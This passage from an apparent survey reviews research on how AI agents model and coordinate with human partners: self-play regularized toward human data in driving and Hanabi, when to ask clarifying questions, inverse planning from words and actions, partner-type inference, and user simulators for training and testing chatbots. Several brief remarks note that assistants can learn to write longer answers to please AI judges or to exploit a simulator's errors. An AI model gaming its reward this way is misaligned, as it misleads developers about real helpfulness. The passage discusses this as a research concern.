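On the road, designers have used the same penalty to train the AI itself instead of a model of its partner. In Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, cars learn by self-play in simulated traffic and earn a reward only for reaching their destination. Nothing in this reward favours one side of the road over the other. The researchers therefore cloned 30 minutes of recorded driving and trained the cars to minimise

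$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\tau \,\Vert\, \pi),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss. In one of their main comparisons $\lambda$ was only 0.06.

Cars driving among copies of themselves in familiar scenes reached their destination about 93% of the time, with or without the penalty. The penalty made a difference in 10,000 new scenes where every other car followed its recorded path.

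| Training | Reached destination | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone only | 44.0% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| Self-play | 67.4% | 7.0% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with penalty | 76.3% | 9.3% | 14.7% |
| Practice among recorded cars, with penalty | 72.7% | 11.9% | 11.4% |

The penalty nearly halved collisions, but cars left the road slightly more often, probably because the clone itself left the road very often. Training among recorded human drivers led to fewer collisions than self-play with the penalty, but fewer cars reached their destinations.

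A collision rate of nearly 15% is still far too high for real traffic. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea with much more simulated practice, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, and varied the amount of human data. They also counted the collisions that the AI's car caused separately, since a recorded driver cannot brake for it and may hit it from behind.

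| Recorded driving used | Collisions the AI caused | Left the road | Arrived without incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Half an hour of human driving data removed two thirds of the collisions the AI caused. A system that relied mainly on imitation caused collisions in 12.5% of scenes after learning from 30 minutes of driving, and in 1.6% after learning from 52 days. Self-play can teach the car to drive, so the recordings only need to shift its behavior towards human conventions.

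Thirty minutes of data hardly changed the share of trips without incident, because more cars left the road. With ten minutes, that share fell. The benefit at 30 minutes was therefore limited to better coordination with other drivers, and the overall success rate improved only modestly with more data. The 30-minute figure also understates the human information used, because the road layouts, starting positions and destinations in training all came from real traffic recordings.

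Neither driving study involved live people. Recorded cars reflect human driving habits but don't react to an unusual manoeuvre, whereas a live driver might yield, speed up or become confused. Cornelisse and colleagues also test with simulated cars, which keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead by following simple rules rather than human judgment.

### When the human data are too thin

Hanabi shows that a small sample of human behaviour is not always enough, though the driving results might suggest it is. Dizdarević and colleagues built their human proxies from the full collection of recorded games and still needed the same kind of penalty. When they started from a clone and left the penalty out, further self-play produced agents that were weak, incompatible with human play, or both.

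Entrants to the challenge receive only 3,079 games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. The table gives the average scores, out of 25, that different methods earned with the proxies.

| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning (no human games) | 21.04 | – |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play (no human games) | 14.01 | 11.55 |
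| Other-Play (no human games) | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Self-play with a penalty for leaving the clone | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Plain self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the players' conventions in its prompt | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 without them | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 3.31 |

With two players, the method that mixes cloning and self-play did much worse than both Off-Belief Learning, which is designed for coordination with strangers, and a best response to a clone, even though the proxies were themselves made with a version of this method. A likely reason is that the value of a Hanabi hint depends on detailed conventions, which a clone learns poorly from so few games. Penalizing departures from a poor clone then preserves some of its errors. In driving, by contrast, even a rough preference for the right lane helps.

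DeepSeek-R1, a general language model from early 2025 with no training for Hanabi, scored highest in the three-player game. It played only 100 games, while the other methods played 1,000, so its small lead over penalised self-play could be due to chance. In the two-player game, a written description of the players' conventions nearly doubled its score. Written rules can therefore supply some of what other methods have to extract from recordings, though not enough in this case.

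The challenge also measured how well some of these agents predicted human moves. Penalised self-play had an error of 0.96 in the two-player game, close to the clone's 0.86. The best response to a clone had an error of 10.82 but was a much better partner. An agent that plays like people is not necessarily their best partner, which is why Diplodocus uses one $\lambda$ for its model of other players and a lower one for its own moves. No small-sample entry in the table makes this separation with a mixed model; each either uses a penalty to imitate people or responds to a plain clone. The challenge therefore has not tested whether, with only 1,858 games, a best response to a piKL-style model would beat Off-Belief Learning.

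## Asking the person and updating during the task

The partner models described so far are all finished before the AI meets its partner. During the task, the AI can also learn about the particular person it is helping by asking her questions and revising its expectations as she works. It still needs assumptions to interpret her answers and actions.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a robot thinks a cook is making a stew with probability 0.7 and a salad with probability 0.3. The right help earns 10 points, the wrong help loses 10, and asking a question loses 1 because it interrupts the cook. If the robot starts on the stew at once, it earns $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 10 = 4$ points on average. If it asks first and the cook always answers correctly, it earns $10 - 1 = 9$.

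But the cook may mishear the question, answer without thinking, or not have decided yet. If her answer is right with probability $r$ and the robot follows it, the average is $10r - 10(1-r) - 1 = 20r - 11$.

| How often her answers are right | Ask and follow the answer | Act at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 4 |
| 75% | 4 | 4 |
| 60% | 1 | 4 |

If her answers are right less than 75% of the time, the robot does better to act without asking. A robot that correctly estimated her accuracy at 60% would make the stew whatever she said, so asking would only lose it 1 point. A robot that wrongly relied on her answers would score 3 points lower than if it had not asked. A robot that asks questions therefore also needs a partner model that describes how people answer.

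The errors may also favor one answer. Suppose the robot asks, "You're making a salad, right?" Everyone making a salad says yes, but so do four in ten of those making a stew, out of politeness or because they are busy. A "no" is completely reliable, but after a "yes" the chance of salad is only 52%. In all, 72% of the answers are right, so the robot averages 3.4 points and should not have asked. An open question, such as "What are you making?", might have been worth the interruption.

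M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the general formula. The value of asking question $a$ after conversation $h$ is

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\left[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h,a,o]\right] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h],$$

where $o$ is the answer, $y$ is what the assistant could produce, and $U$ is its value to the user. In the kitchen this value is 6 points for a cook who always answers correctly and 2 for one who is right 80% of the time, before subtracting the cost of the interruption. The model of how people answer enters through the average over $o$.

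People seem to weigh questions in a similar way. In *Act or Clarify*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people to imagine situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. They could list everything, name only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer wanted. In their model, a short answer is worth 1 if it covers the right category and 0 if it doesn't, and a full list is worth $1-\delta$ because it takes effort. If the customer wants the less likely category with probability $\varepsilon$, the bartender's *expected regret*, the average loss from acting now instead of with full information, is the smaller of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. A question is therefore valuable only if the customer's wishes are unclear and the full list is long.

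People's choices fitted this pattern. Uncertainty about the customer made them more likely to ask when there were eight drinks, but had no clear effect when there were four.

In a second experiment, 118 people rated how likely they would be to ask or act after a request such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" Going from one cabinet to two raised the rating for a clarifying question by about 20 points out of 100, but adding a third did not raise it further. The seriousness of a mistake had a much smaller effect, about 4 points, even though the serious mistakes included breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. People therefore responded to whether they were unsure, but less to how unsure they were or how serious a mistake would be. An assistant that follows the formula exactly may therefore ask when a person would not expect it. However, participants rated imagined situations, and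 they might ask more carefully if a mistake had real consequences.

### Assistants that learn to ask

Language models made it practical to ask people open-ended questions about almost any task. In an early example, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), a language model interviewed people about what they wanted. Their answers were often more informative than instructions they wrote unprompted, and they said the interview took less effort.

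That model relied on prompting, whereas M R and colleagues trained an assistant to choose better questions, using image generation as the task. They took very detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details, and rewrote the rest as a short request. The assistant, based on the small language model Qwen3-8B, could question a simulated user who knew the full description. It then wrote its own description and was rewarded according to the share of missing details it recovered.

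When the models asked as many questions as there were missing details, the untrained model recovered 28% of the details and the trained one 78%. Without questions, the untrained model recovered 15% and the trained one 14%. The training therefore improved the assistant's questions, not its ability to guess what people usually want in a picture.

The training was less successful at teaching the assistant when to stop asking questions. When the trained assistants could decide this themselves, they asked fewer questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. This is unsurprising, since they had trained with a fixed number of questions and had never been penalized for asking one. M R and colleagues also trained a version with simulated users who could lose patience at any time, expecting it to ask its most valuable questions first. With impatient users, this version recovered slightly less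 than the one trained with patient users.

In a preregistered study, 76 people each saw six photographs, one at a time, and tried to get the assistant to reproduce them. For each photograph, they wrote a request and then answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. They worked with the trained assistant for half of the photographs and the untrained one for the rest. With the trained assistant, the final images matched the photographs significantly better, although people answered fewer questions and spent less time.

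The assistant kept asking questions until the person stopped it, so the study tested which questions to ask but not whether to ask at all. Answering was also unusually easy, because participants could look at the photograph to find the right answer to nearly every question. Someone ordering a picture for a birthday card may not have thought about what colour the balloons should be until the assistant asks, and may then pick one at random.

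In simulation, the trained assistant's questions were 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained model's, and the answers were 7 to 10 words longer, which is a possible drawback. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives some evidence that length matters less than whether the questions are useful. Annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions and judged which was more tiring. When they found one more tiring, 74% of the time it was the one whose questions were less worth asking. It was the one with more words in its questions 57% of the time, which is close to chance.

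The 1-point penalty in the kitchen example is therefore too simple, because a pointless question gains little information and also annoys people more than a useful one. Many evaluations count questions, which doesn't capture this difference.

An assistant can also save the person effort by predicting their response to a draft and fixing likely complaints before showing it. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), adding this prediction to the assistant's training cut the number of replies the user had to give by 8% in coding and 17% in writing, and also raised the task score. But an assistant that predicts objections instead of hearing them is relying on its partner model again, and if that model is wrong about an unusual user, the assistant may revise a draft the user would have liked.

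### Reading instructions and actions together

An assistant can sometimes resolve an ambiguous request by watching what the person is doing. If someone carrying a tray asks "Can you hold that door?", they probably mean the door they are walking towards.

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that combines both kinds of evidence. It assumes that the person has a goal $g$ and makes a joint plan $\pi$, which covers what both she and the assistant should do. She then acts on her part of the plan, with some noise, and may mention a few of its important steps aloud. The assistant works backwards from what she does and says. Leaving out some details, its belief after several steps is

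$$P(g, \pi \mid \text{actions, words}) \propto P(g,\pi) \prod_t P(a^H_t \mid s_t, \pi)\, P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi),$$

where $a^H_t$ is her action and $u_t$ what she said. The probability of an action comes from noisy rationality. For the words, the assistant lists short commands that would fit the plan, and a language model estimates how likely someone is to express each command in those words. Because the two probabilities multiply, weak evidence can add up. If her movements favour one goal by 2 to 1 and her words favour it by 3 to 1, the combined odds are 6 to 1.

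The formula leaves out the assistant's own actions, even though the joint plan includes them. If the assistant counted them as evidence, it might notice that it had been standing still and conclude that the person wants something that needs no help.

CLIPS can help while it is still uncertain about the person's goal. It takes the action with the lowest expected remaining cost across the plans it considers possible. Suppose a player asks for "the red door" when there are two. She probably wants a blue gem (60%) but may want a green one (40%). The first door leads only to the blue gem, with a cost of 5 if she wants that gem and 15 if she wants the green one. The second leads to both, at a cost of 6 either way. The expected costs are 9 and 6, so the assistant opens the second door, although the first would be better for her more likely goal. CLIPS made the same choice in a test problem of this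 kind.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested it on 30 puzzles in which a player needs keys to reach one of four gems, and on 25 household problems. They also showed 100 people what the player did and said in the puzzles, then asked them which gem the player wanted and how the assistant should help. These are the results for the puzzles.

| Who interprets the player | Probability given to the right gem | Share of the right help chosen | Time to reach the goal, compared with CLIPS |
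|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 85% | – |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 1.00 |
| CLIPS with words only | 0.55 | 83% | 1.26 |
| CLIPS with actions only | 0.31 | 40% | 1.68 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 37% | – |

Inferring the gem from the player's actions alone was barely better than guessing among the four, because she often spoke before her route had revealed much. Using her actions and words together gave the right gem a much higher probability than using her words alone. CLIPS's judgments about which gems were likely also correlated closely with people's (0.93). GPT-4V dates from 2023, so its low score is not evidence about current models.

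The 100 people judged other players' situations and never received help themselves. To measure the time savings, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues paired CLIPS with a simulated player who followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes people do. A real person might have no plan for the assistant, or might change her plan when the assistant does something unexpected. CLIPS also checks every possible goal and plan, which is feasible with four gems but not with the enormous number of possible houses in the Minecraft task.

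CLIPS cannot ask questions, and its rule for choosing help would not work for deciding when to ask. The rule averages costs as if the assistant will know the goal from the next step on, so it assigns no value to learning the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest having the assistant plan over its own future beliefs, which would let it compare asking with acting, as in the kitchen example.

### When words and choices disagree

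CLIPS models a person's words and actions as coming from the same plan. If the two conflict, the assistant can attribute the mismatch only to noise in one or the other.

Suppose a robot thinks stew and salad are equally likely. The cook says she is making a salad, then reaches for the potatoes. The robot assumes that what she says is right 80% of the time. If it also assumes that she takes a fitting ingredient 73% of the time ($\beta = 1$ in the earlier example), the odds of salad to stew are $0.8 \times 0.27$ to $0.2 \times 0.73$, so salad has a 60% chance. If it assumes $\beta = 5$, the chance drops to 3%. The robot can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, depending on how reliable it assumes her words and actions are.

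With a belief of 60%, acting at once is worth only about 2 points at the stakes used earlier, so this is a particularly good time to ask. If told "You said salad, but those are potatoes," she may explain that she has changed her mind or is making a potato salad.

Other disagreements are not mistakes. A woman may say that she wants to drink less coffee and still have one every morning. She may mean it and be giving in to habit, in which case the assistant should stop putting the coffee machine on, or she may like her coffee and be saying what she thinks she ought to say. Her statement and her behaviour fit both explanations, and asking her again would only produce another statement that fits both. As Armstrong and Mindermann argued about behaviour, the assistant needs an assumption, in this case about whether her statement or her behaviour counts as what she wants. The designer has to supply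 that assumption or let her decide. She could tell the assistant in advance to hold her to her resolution, but the designer would still have to choose whether it should obey that instruction or a later request for coffee.

People can also answer through their actions, as the Minecraft builders did when they corrected AssistanceZero. A person making a correction is reacting to something in front of her, so she doesn't have to know beforehand what she wants.

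### Expecting the person to signal

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study a robot that expects people to teach it through their actions. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes, and two blocks are already stacked. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places the first block and the robot places the second. Each correct block earns 1 point, and each wrong block loses 1.

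A literal robot assumes that the person builds as if she were alone. Someone who wants the wide shape would then always start at the side, while someone who wants the tall one would do so half the time. If the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of $b$, a block at the side raises this to $2b/(1+b)$. For $b = 0.2$, this is only 1/3, so the robot puts its block on top and builds the tall shape. She cannot prevent this, however rational the robot believes her to be.

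A *pragmatic* robot, like the pedagogic one described earlier, expects her to signal which shape she wants. If she wants the tall shape, she can start on top, which is just as good for building and much clearer. The pragmatic robot reads a block on top as "tall" and a block at the side as "wide". If she signals this way, the pair always builds the right shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result in any game where every goal has its own signal and sending it doesn't hinder the goal.

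Their reward tables also let us calculate what happens when the person does not signal. If someone who wants the tall shape starts at the side half the time, the robot will add a second block there on those occasions. For $b = 0.2$, the average scores are as follows.

| | Person signals | Person builds as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic robot | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The order matches Milli and Dragan's theorem about the loss from wrongly assuming that a person is teaching. The pragmatic robot is the better choice here only if more than half of people signal. In general, the required share is $(1-3b)/(1-b)$ when $b$ is below 1/3, and above that the pragmatic robot is never worse. At $b = 0.01$ the share is 98%. The pragmatic robot helps most when a person's goal is very unlikely, but it is then the better choice only if almost everyone else avoids the misleading move.

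Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend it on other grounds. A person who understands the signals can get the shape she wants whatever the robot believed beforehand, whereas the literal robot can leave her with no way to do so. That is an advantage if people work with the same robot often enough to learn the signals.

It is less clear that people would find the code without practice. The person in the model finds it by imagining a literal robot that sometimes acts at random, then choosing the block that gives her the better chance. For $b = 0.2$, a person who wants the tall shape gains 0.44 points by starting on top if she imagines a fairly random robot ($\beta = 1$). If she imagines a nearly deterministic one ($\beta = 10$), she gains only about 0.003 points, too little for most people to notice. The paper's evidence is proofs and calculations for this example, with no human participants.

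### Working out the partner's type during play

In a game like Overcooked, there is often no time for questions, but the AI can watch how its partner plays and adapt. An agent trained with a varied pool of partners may learn to do this implicitly, or it may settle on one compromise that works tolerably with everyone. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with a guessing game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and Bob guesses the number or passes. Each Alice has her own code, which Bob could learn over 16 rounds because he sees the right number after each one. As the researchers added more Alices to the training, a single agent trained with all of them increasingly failed to adapt.

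The alternative is to give the AI an explicit list of partner types and a suitable response to each. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents a method called TALENTS that works in four steps:

1. Train a generative model of partners' styles on games between artificial partners, as Liang and colleagues did.
2. Group similar styles into clusters, which become the partner types.
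3. Train a cooperating agent with partners generated from each cluster, and tell it which type it is playing with.
4. With a new partner, have the model predict the next action for every type, and shift belief towards the types that predicted well.

The last step uses a rule called *fixed share*. If type $c$ has weight $w_c$ and gave the partner's actual action the probability $p_c$, the new weight is

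$$w_c^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{w_c\, p_c^{\eta}}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j^{\eta}} + \frac{\alpha}{K},$$

where $K$ is the number of types, $\eta$ sets the speed of learning, and $\alpha$ is a small number. At $\eta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, this is Bayes' rule. The extra term returns a little weight to every type after each action, in case the partner has changed.

Suppose there are two types, and each action is three times as likely under the partner's true type as under the other. After 20 actions, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 3.5 billion to 1 for the true type. If the partner then switches, the agent needs another 20 actions to return to even odds. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the probability of the other type never falls below about 4%, and it becomes the more likely type within three actions of the switch. When the researchers replaced an artificial partner halfway through a game, an agent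 without the sharing term failed to detect the change and scored lower in the second half.

In a study with 119 people, TALENTS, which was trained without human data, scored significantly higher than both an agent trained with Liang and colleagues' generative method and a plain best response to the pool. People also rated it more fluent and trustworthy than the plain best response. But the study did not test a version of TALENTS without the sharing term, or one that ignored the partner's type, so it is unclear how much of the gain with people came from adapting during play.

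Ni and colleagues group partners by who they work well with, which is a more direct criterion than style. They pair up the agents in their pool and compare the scores with what each agent earns with its own training partner. Two agents that look different but work well with each other's partners go in the same group, because one response suits both. A separate agent specialises in each group. During play, neural networks predict the partner's intentions, such as fetching an onion, and the AI switches to the specialist for the group whose predictions fit best.

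With unfamiliar artificial partners, this approach did at least as well as a single best response in six of seven Overcooked kitchens, and in all seven when the agents could see only part of the kitchen. Its advantage grew with the number of training partners in the guessing game and in the Counter Circuit kitchen. These tests involved no people, and the unfamiliar partners came from the same training procedure as the familiar ones.

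All of this requires the agent to see its partner. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that, when its partner is out of view, keeps estimating where they are and what they will do next. In training, the location estimate combines the partner's true position with the squares they could have reached since the agent last saw them. In a test with artificial partners, switching off these estimates lowered the score most with partners who spent the most time out of sight. In a study with 66 people, the agent scored higher than two agents based on generative models, and people most often ranked it as the easiest to work with.

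None of these methods handles a partner outside the set of known types well. The TALENTS paper argues from the mathematics of fixed share that the agent will then do no worse than the best response to the closest known type. However, the guarantee concerns how well the types predict the partner's actions, and the best response to the most predictive type may not earn the most soup. The paper acknowledges that the agent can adapt only to partners who behave similarly to those in its training data.

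The update can also hide the problem, because it only compares the types with each other. Suppose one type typically gives a person's actions a probability of 2% and the other gives them 1%. Both predict her far worse than a random guess among six actions, which would give 17%. Yet after seven such actions, Bayes' rule favours the first type by 128 to 1, and even with $\alpha = 0.05$ the AI eventually becomes about 95% sure of it. A simple safeguard would be to add a type that acts at random. In this case, that type would quickly become more probable than the other two, and the AI could then play cautiously or, if the task allows it, ask the person what she is trying to do.

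## Simulated users for training language-model assistants

Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter may send several messages before getting what she wants, each depending on the reply before it. To learn from whole conversations like this, an assistant needs a partner who responds to whatever it writes. In one recent experiment, the partner had to respond about 100,000 times. Hiring people for this would be very expensive, so developers often use a *user simulator*, a language model that writes the user's side of the conversation. M R and colleagues' assistant, for instance, learned to ask questions by talking to one.

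### The simulator as a partner model

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants in four steps:

1. They took a real conversation from WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and OpenAI's models, and had a language model summarise what the user wanted. This summary is the intent, $z$.
2. The simulator, which sees $z$, and the assistant, which doesn't, took turns writing messages until the simulator ended the conversation or each had written five.
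3. Two other language models, acting as judges, read $z$ and the conversation and scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The average was the reward.
4. They ran five conversations from each starting point and made the assistant's replies in the better-scoring ones more likely.

The assistant's policy $\pi_R$ therefore maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{score}(z, u_1, a_1, \dots, u_n, a_n)\right], \qquad u_{t+1} \sim \hat\pi_H(\cdot \mid z, u_1, a_1, \dots, u_t, a_t),$$

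where $u_t$ is a user message, $a_t$ a reply and $\hat\pi_H$ the simulator. This is close to an assistance game with a fixed human policy. The intent takes the place of $\theta$, and the assistant learns a best response to the simulator. But the score comes from the judges, so even a perfect simulator would not help if the judges reward the wrong things.

Everything the assistant learns about how users react comes from the simulator. Suppose the assistant earns 6 points for writing a draft immediately. If it asks a question first, it earns 9 points if the user answers and 4 if she doesn't, so asking is worthwhile if more than 40% of users answer. With a simulator that answers 95% of the time, asking earns 8.75 points on average, so the assistant learns to ask. If only 30% of real users answer, asking earns an average of 5.5 points and the assistant would have done better to write the draft,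 but the training scores would not show this.

### Playing a user or learning from users

The most common simulator is a general language model prompted to play a user. Suh and colleagues used a prompt from earlier work that instructs the model to start with vague requests, put in little effort and make occasional mistakes. Prompting requires no human data, but the simulated users tend to be predictable, cooperative and unusually well organised.

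The alternative is to fine-tune a model, which means training it further, on messages that real users wrote. Suh and colleagues used 268,636 WildChat conversations to train a model to predict the user's next message, and when the user leaves, from the user's intent and the conversation so far. This is behaviour cloning, as with the cloned players in Overcooked, and it has a similar fault, in that the model sometimes repeats its previous message. When this happens, they generate the message again with more randomness.

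The study compared four simulators built from the same model, Qwen2.5-14B. Three were role-players. The first invented the whole conversation from the intent, the second started from a real user's first message, and the third also received a persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. The fourth was the fine-tuned simulator, which also started from real first messages. The assistants all began as the same 3-billion-parameter model and had the same judges and training method, so only the simulator varied.

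### What people thought of the assistants

In one study, 283 people each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the help of two anonymous assistants. In each of at least five turns, they saw both replies side by side, chose one and continued from it. An assistant's win rate is the share of choices it won, with a tie counting as half.

The assistant trained with the first role-player won 50.6% of the time against the assistant as it was before training, so the training had no detectable benefit. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of the time against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-player. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 4 points either way, so both gains are probably real, though modest.

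Suh and colleagues tested all the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users, each with a checklist of what a good reply should do. A different set of judges decided which items each reply met.

| Simulator used in training | Checklist items met | Win rate against untrained, WildBench | Win rate against untrained, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | – |
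| Role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-player, real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% | – |
| Role-player, real first message and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | – |
| Fine-tuned, real first message | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

The benchmark results suggest that fine-tuning only partly explains the difference people noticed. The first and last assistants are 7.9 points apart, and 3.0 of those points come from real first messages, which the first role-player did not have. Personas add 1.1 points, but in a direct comparison the assistant trained with them did not clearly beat the one trained without them. Fine-tuning adds the remaining 3.8. People never tried the two assistants in between, so the human study is evidence for the combined effect of fine-tuning and real first messages.

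Using a larger model as the role-player did not significantly improve the trained assistants. When Suh and colleagues replaced the original role-player with newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the assistants met 57.5% and 59.2% of checklist items, compared with 57.7% before. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%, and the gain from the largest was significant. The larger fine-tuned models also predicted real users' messages better. A stronger role-player may write more fluently without writing more like real users.

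The benefit of the fine-tuned simulator also depended on the type of task. The assistant trained with it met 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist items in creative writing than the one trained with the basic role-player, and 10.2 points more in editing, but the two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those tasks depends mostly on finding a correct answer, so practice with realistic users adds little. The people in their study did only writing tasks, so the advantage they found might be smaller for other kinds of task.

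### Swapping the simulator

An assistant can score well with the simulator it was trained with by learning that simulator's quirks. Suh and colleagues checked for this by pairing the assistants with other simulators, including a second fine-tuned simulator trained on later WildChat conversations. The table gives the training judges' average scores on a 0–100 scale. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because high scores are easier to get with some simulators than with others.

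| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-player | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

When tested with the basic role-player, the assistant trained with it and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator score almost the same. When tested with the later fine-tuned simulator, they score 9.8 points apart. A developer who tested only with the role-player would have missed the difference that people noticed. Repeating the test with a different simulator is therefore an inexpensive check before a study with people.

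It does not predict the size of the benefit, though. Even with the later fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained with the role-player scored 11.9 points above the untrained one, yet people liked the two equally. Part of the reason may be that the same judges set the training reward. Language models used as judges can give long answers higher scores, for example, and an assistant can learn to write longer answers without becoming more helpful.

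It is unclear whether training needs a simulator at all. Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant to write single replies to real, unfinished conversations. It met 61.0% of WildBench items, nearly matching the 61.5% for the best simulator-trained assistant. WildBench suits this method because it asks for one reply to a fixed conversation. With simulated users, the single-reply assistant did slightly worse than the simulator-trained one, and human raters did not compare the two. The advantage over the role-players may therefore come largely from contact with real users' messages, and less from practising whole conversations.

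All of these assistants were small. Repeating the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave the same ranking on WildBench, but people tried only the 3-billion-parameter version. A much larger assistant might already handle untidy requests well and gain less from realistic practice. It might also be better at finding and exploiting a simulator's errors.

That risk applies to fine-tuned simulators too, because they become less reliable when the assistant leads a conversation in a direction unlike the recorded ones. Suh and colleagues suggest starting partway through a real conversation and simulating only a few turns. However, simulating so few turns would make it harder for an assistant to learn actions whose benefits come later, such as asking a question early on.

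### Simulated customers and real ones

Developers also use simulated users to test assistants. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop. The agent can look up and change records but must follow company policy. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues gave the same 165 tasks to 451 people, with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and then to 31 simulators.

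They combined the results into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. It is the average of six scores:

- four for behaviour, covering communication style, how much information the customer gives, how they handle uncertainty and questions, and how they react to problems;
- one for how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people;
- one for how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

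Each behaviour score averages several measurements. If a simulator's average on one of them is $M$ and the human average is $H$, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives $2 \times 15.3 / 64.3$, or about 48 out of 100.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Communication style was the weakest area, where no simulator scored above 60.8 and people scored 87.4. The table shows some of the differences.

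| Behaviour | People | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | – |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% | – |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Messages that express strong certainty | 1.0% | – | 10.6% |
| Messages that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | – |
| Order numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers per message | 2.6 | – | 4.8 |

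In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. A human participant playing the customer answered in fragments, gave details only when asked and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, in the same role, wrote full sentences, gave the agent what it asked for and finished in three turns.

Customers like this make the agent's job easier. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, and its completion rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". An agent that cannot cope with vague or annoyed customers can pass a test that uses these simulators, because they rarely behave that way.

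The simulators were also poor judges of the service. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 55% of the rating scale, and gave it a higher overall score. Training methods like the one Suh and colleagues used may have the same problem, because language models also supply the reward, although their judges scored helpfulness on a different kind of task. The benchmark's own check, which compares the final database with the expected one, also agreed poorly with people, who considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures.

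The human reference also has weaknesses. The participants played customers from a script and had nothing of their own at stake. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to screen the conversations, keeping only those it rated as good role-play. In a trial on 51 conversations, the model rejected 6 of the 40 a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject the more erratic customers, the remaining ones would look more orderly than real customers.

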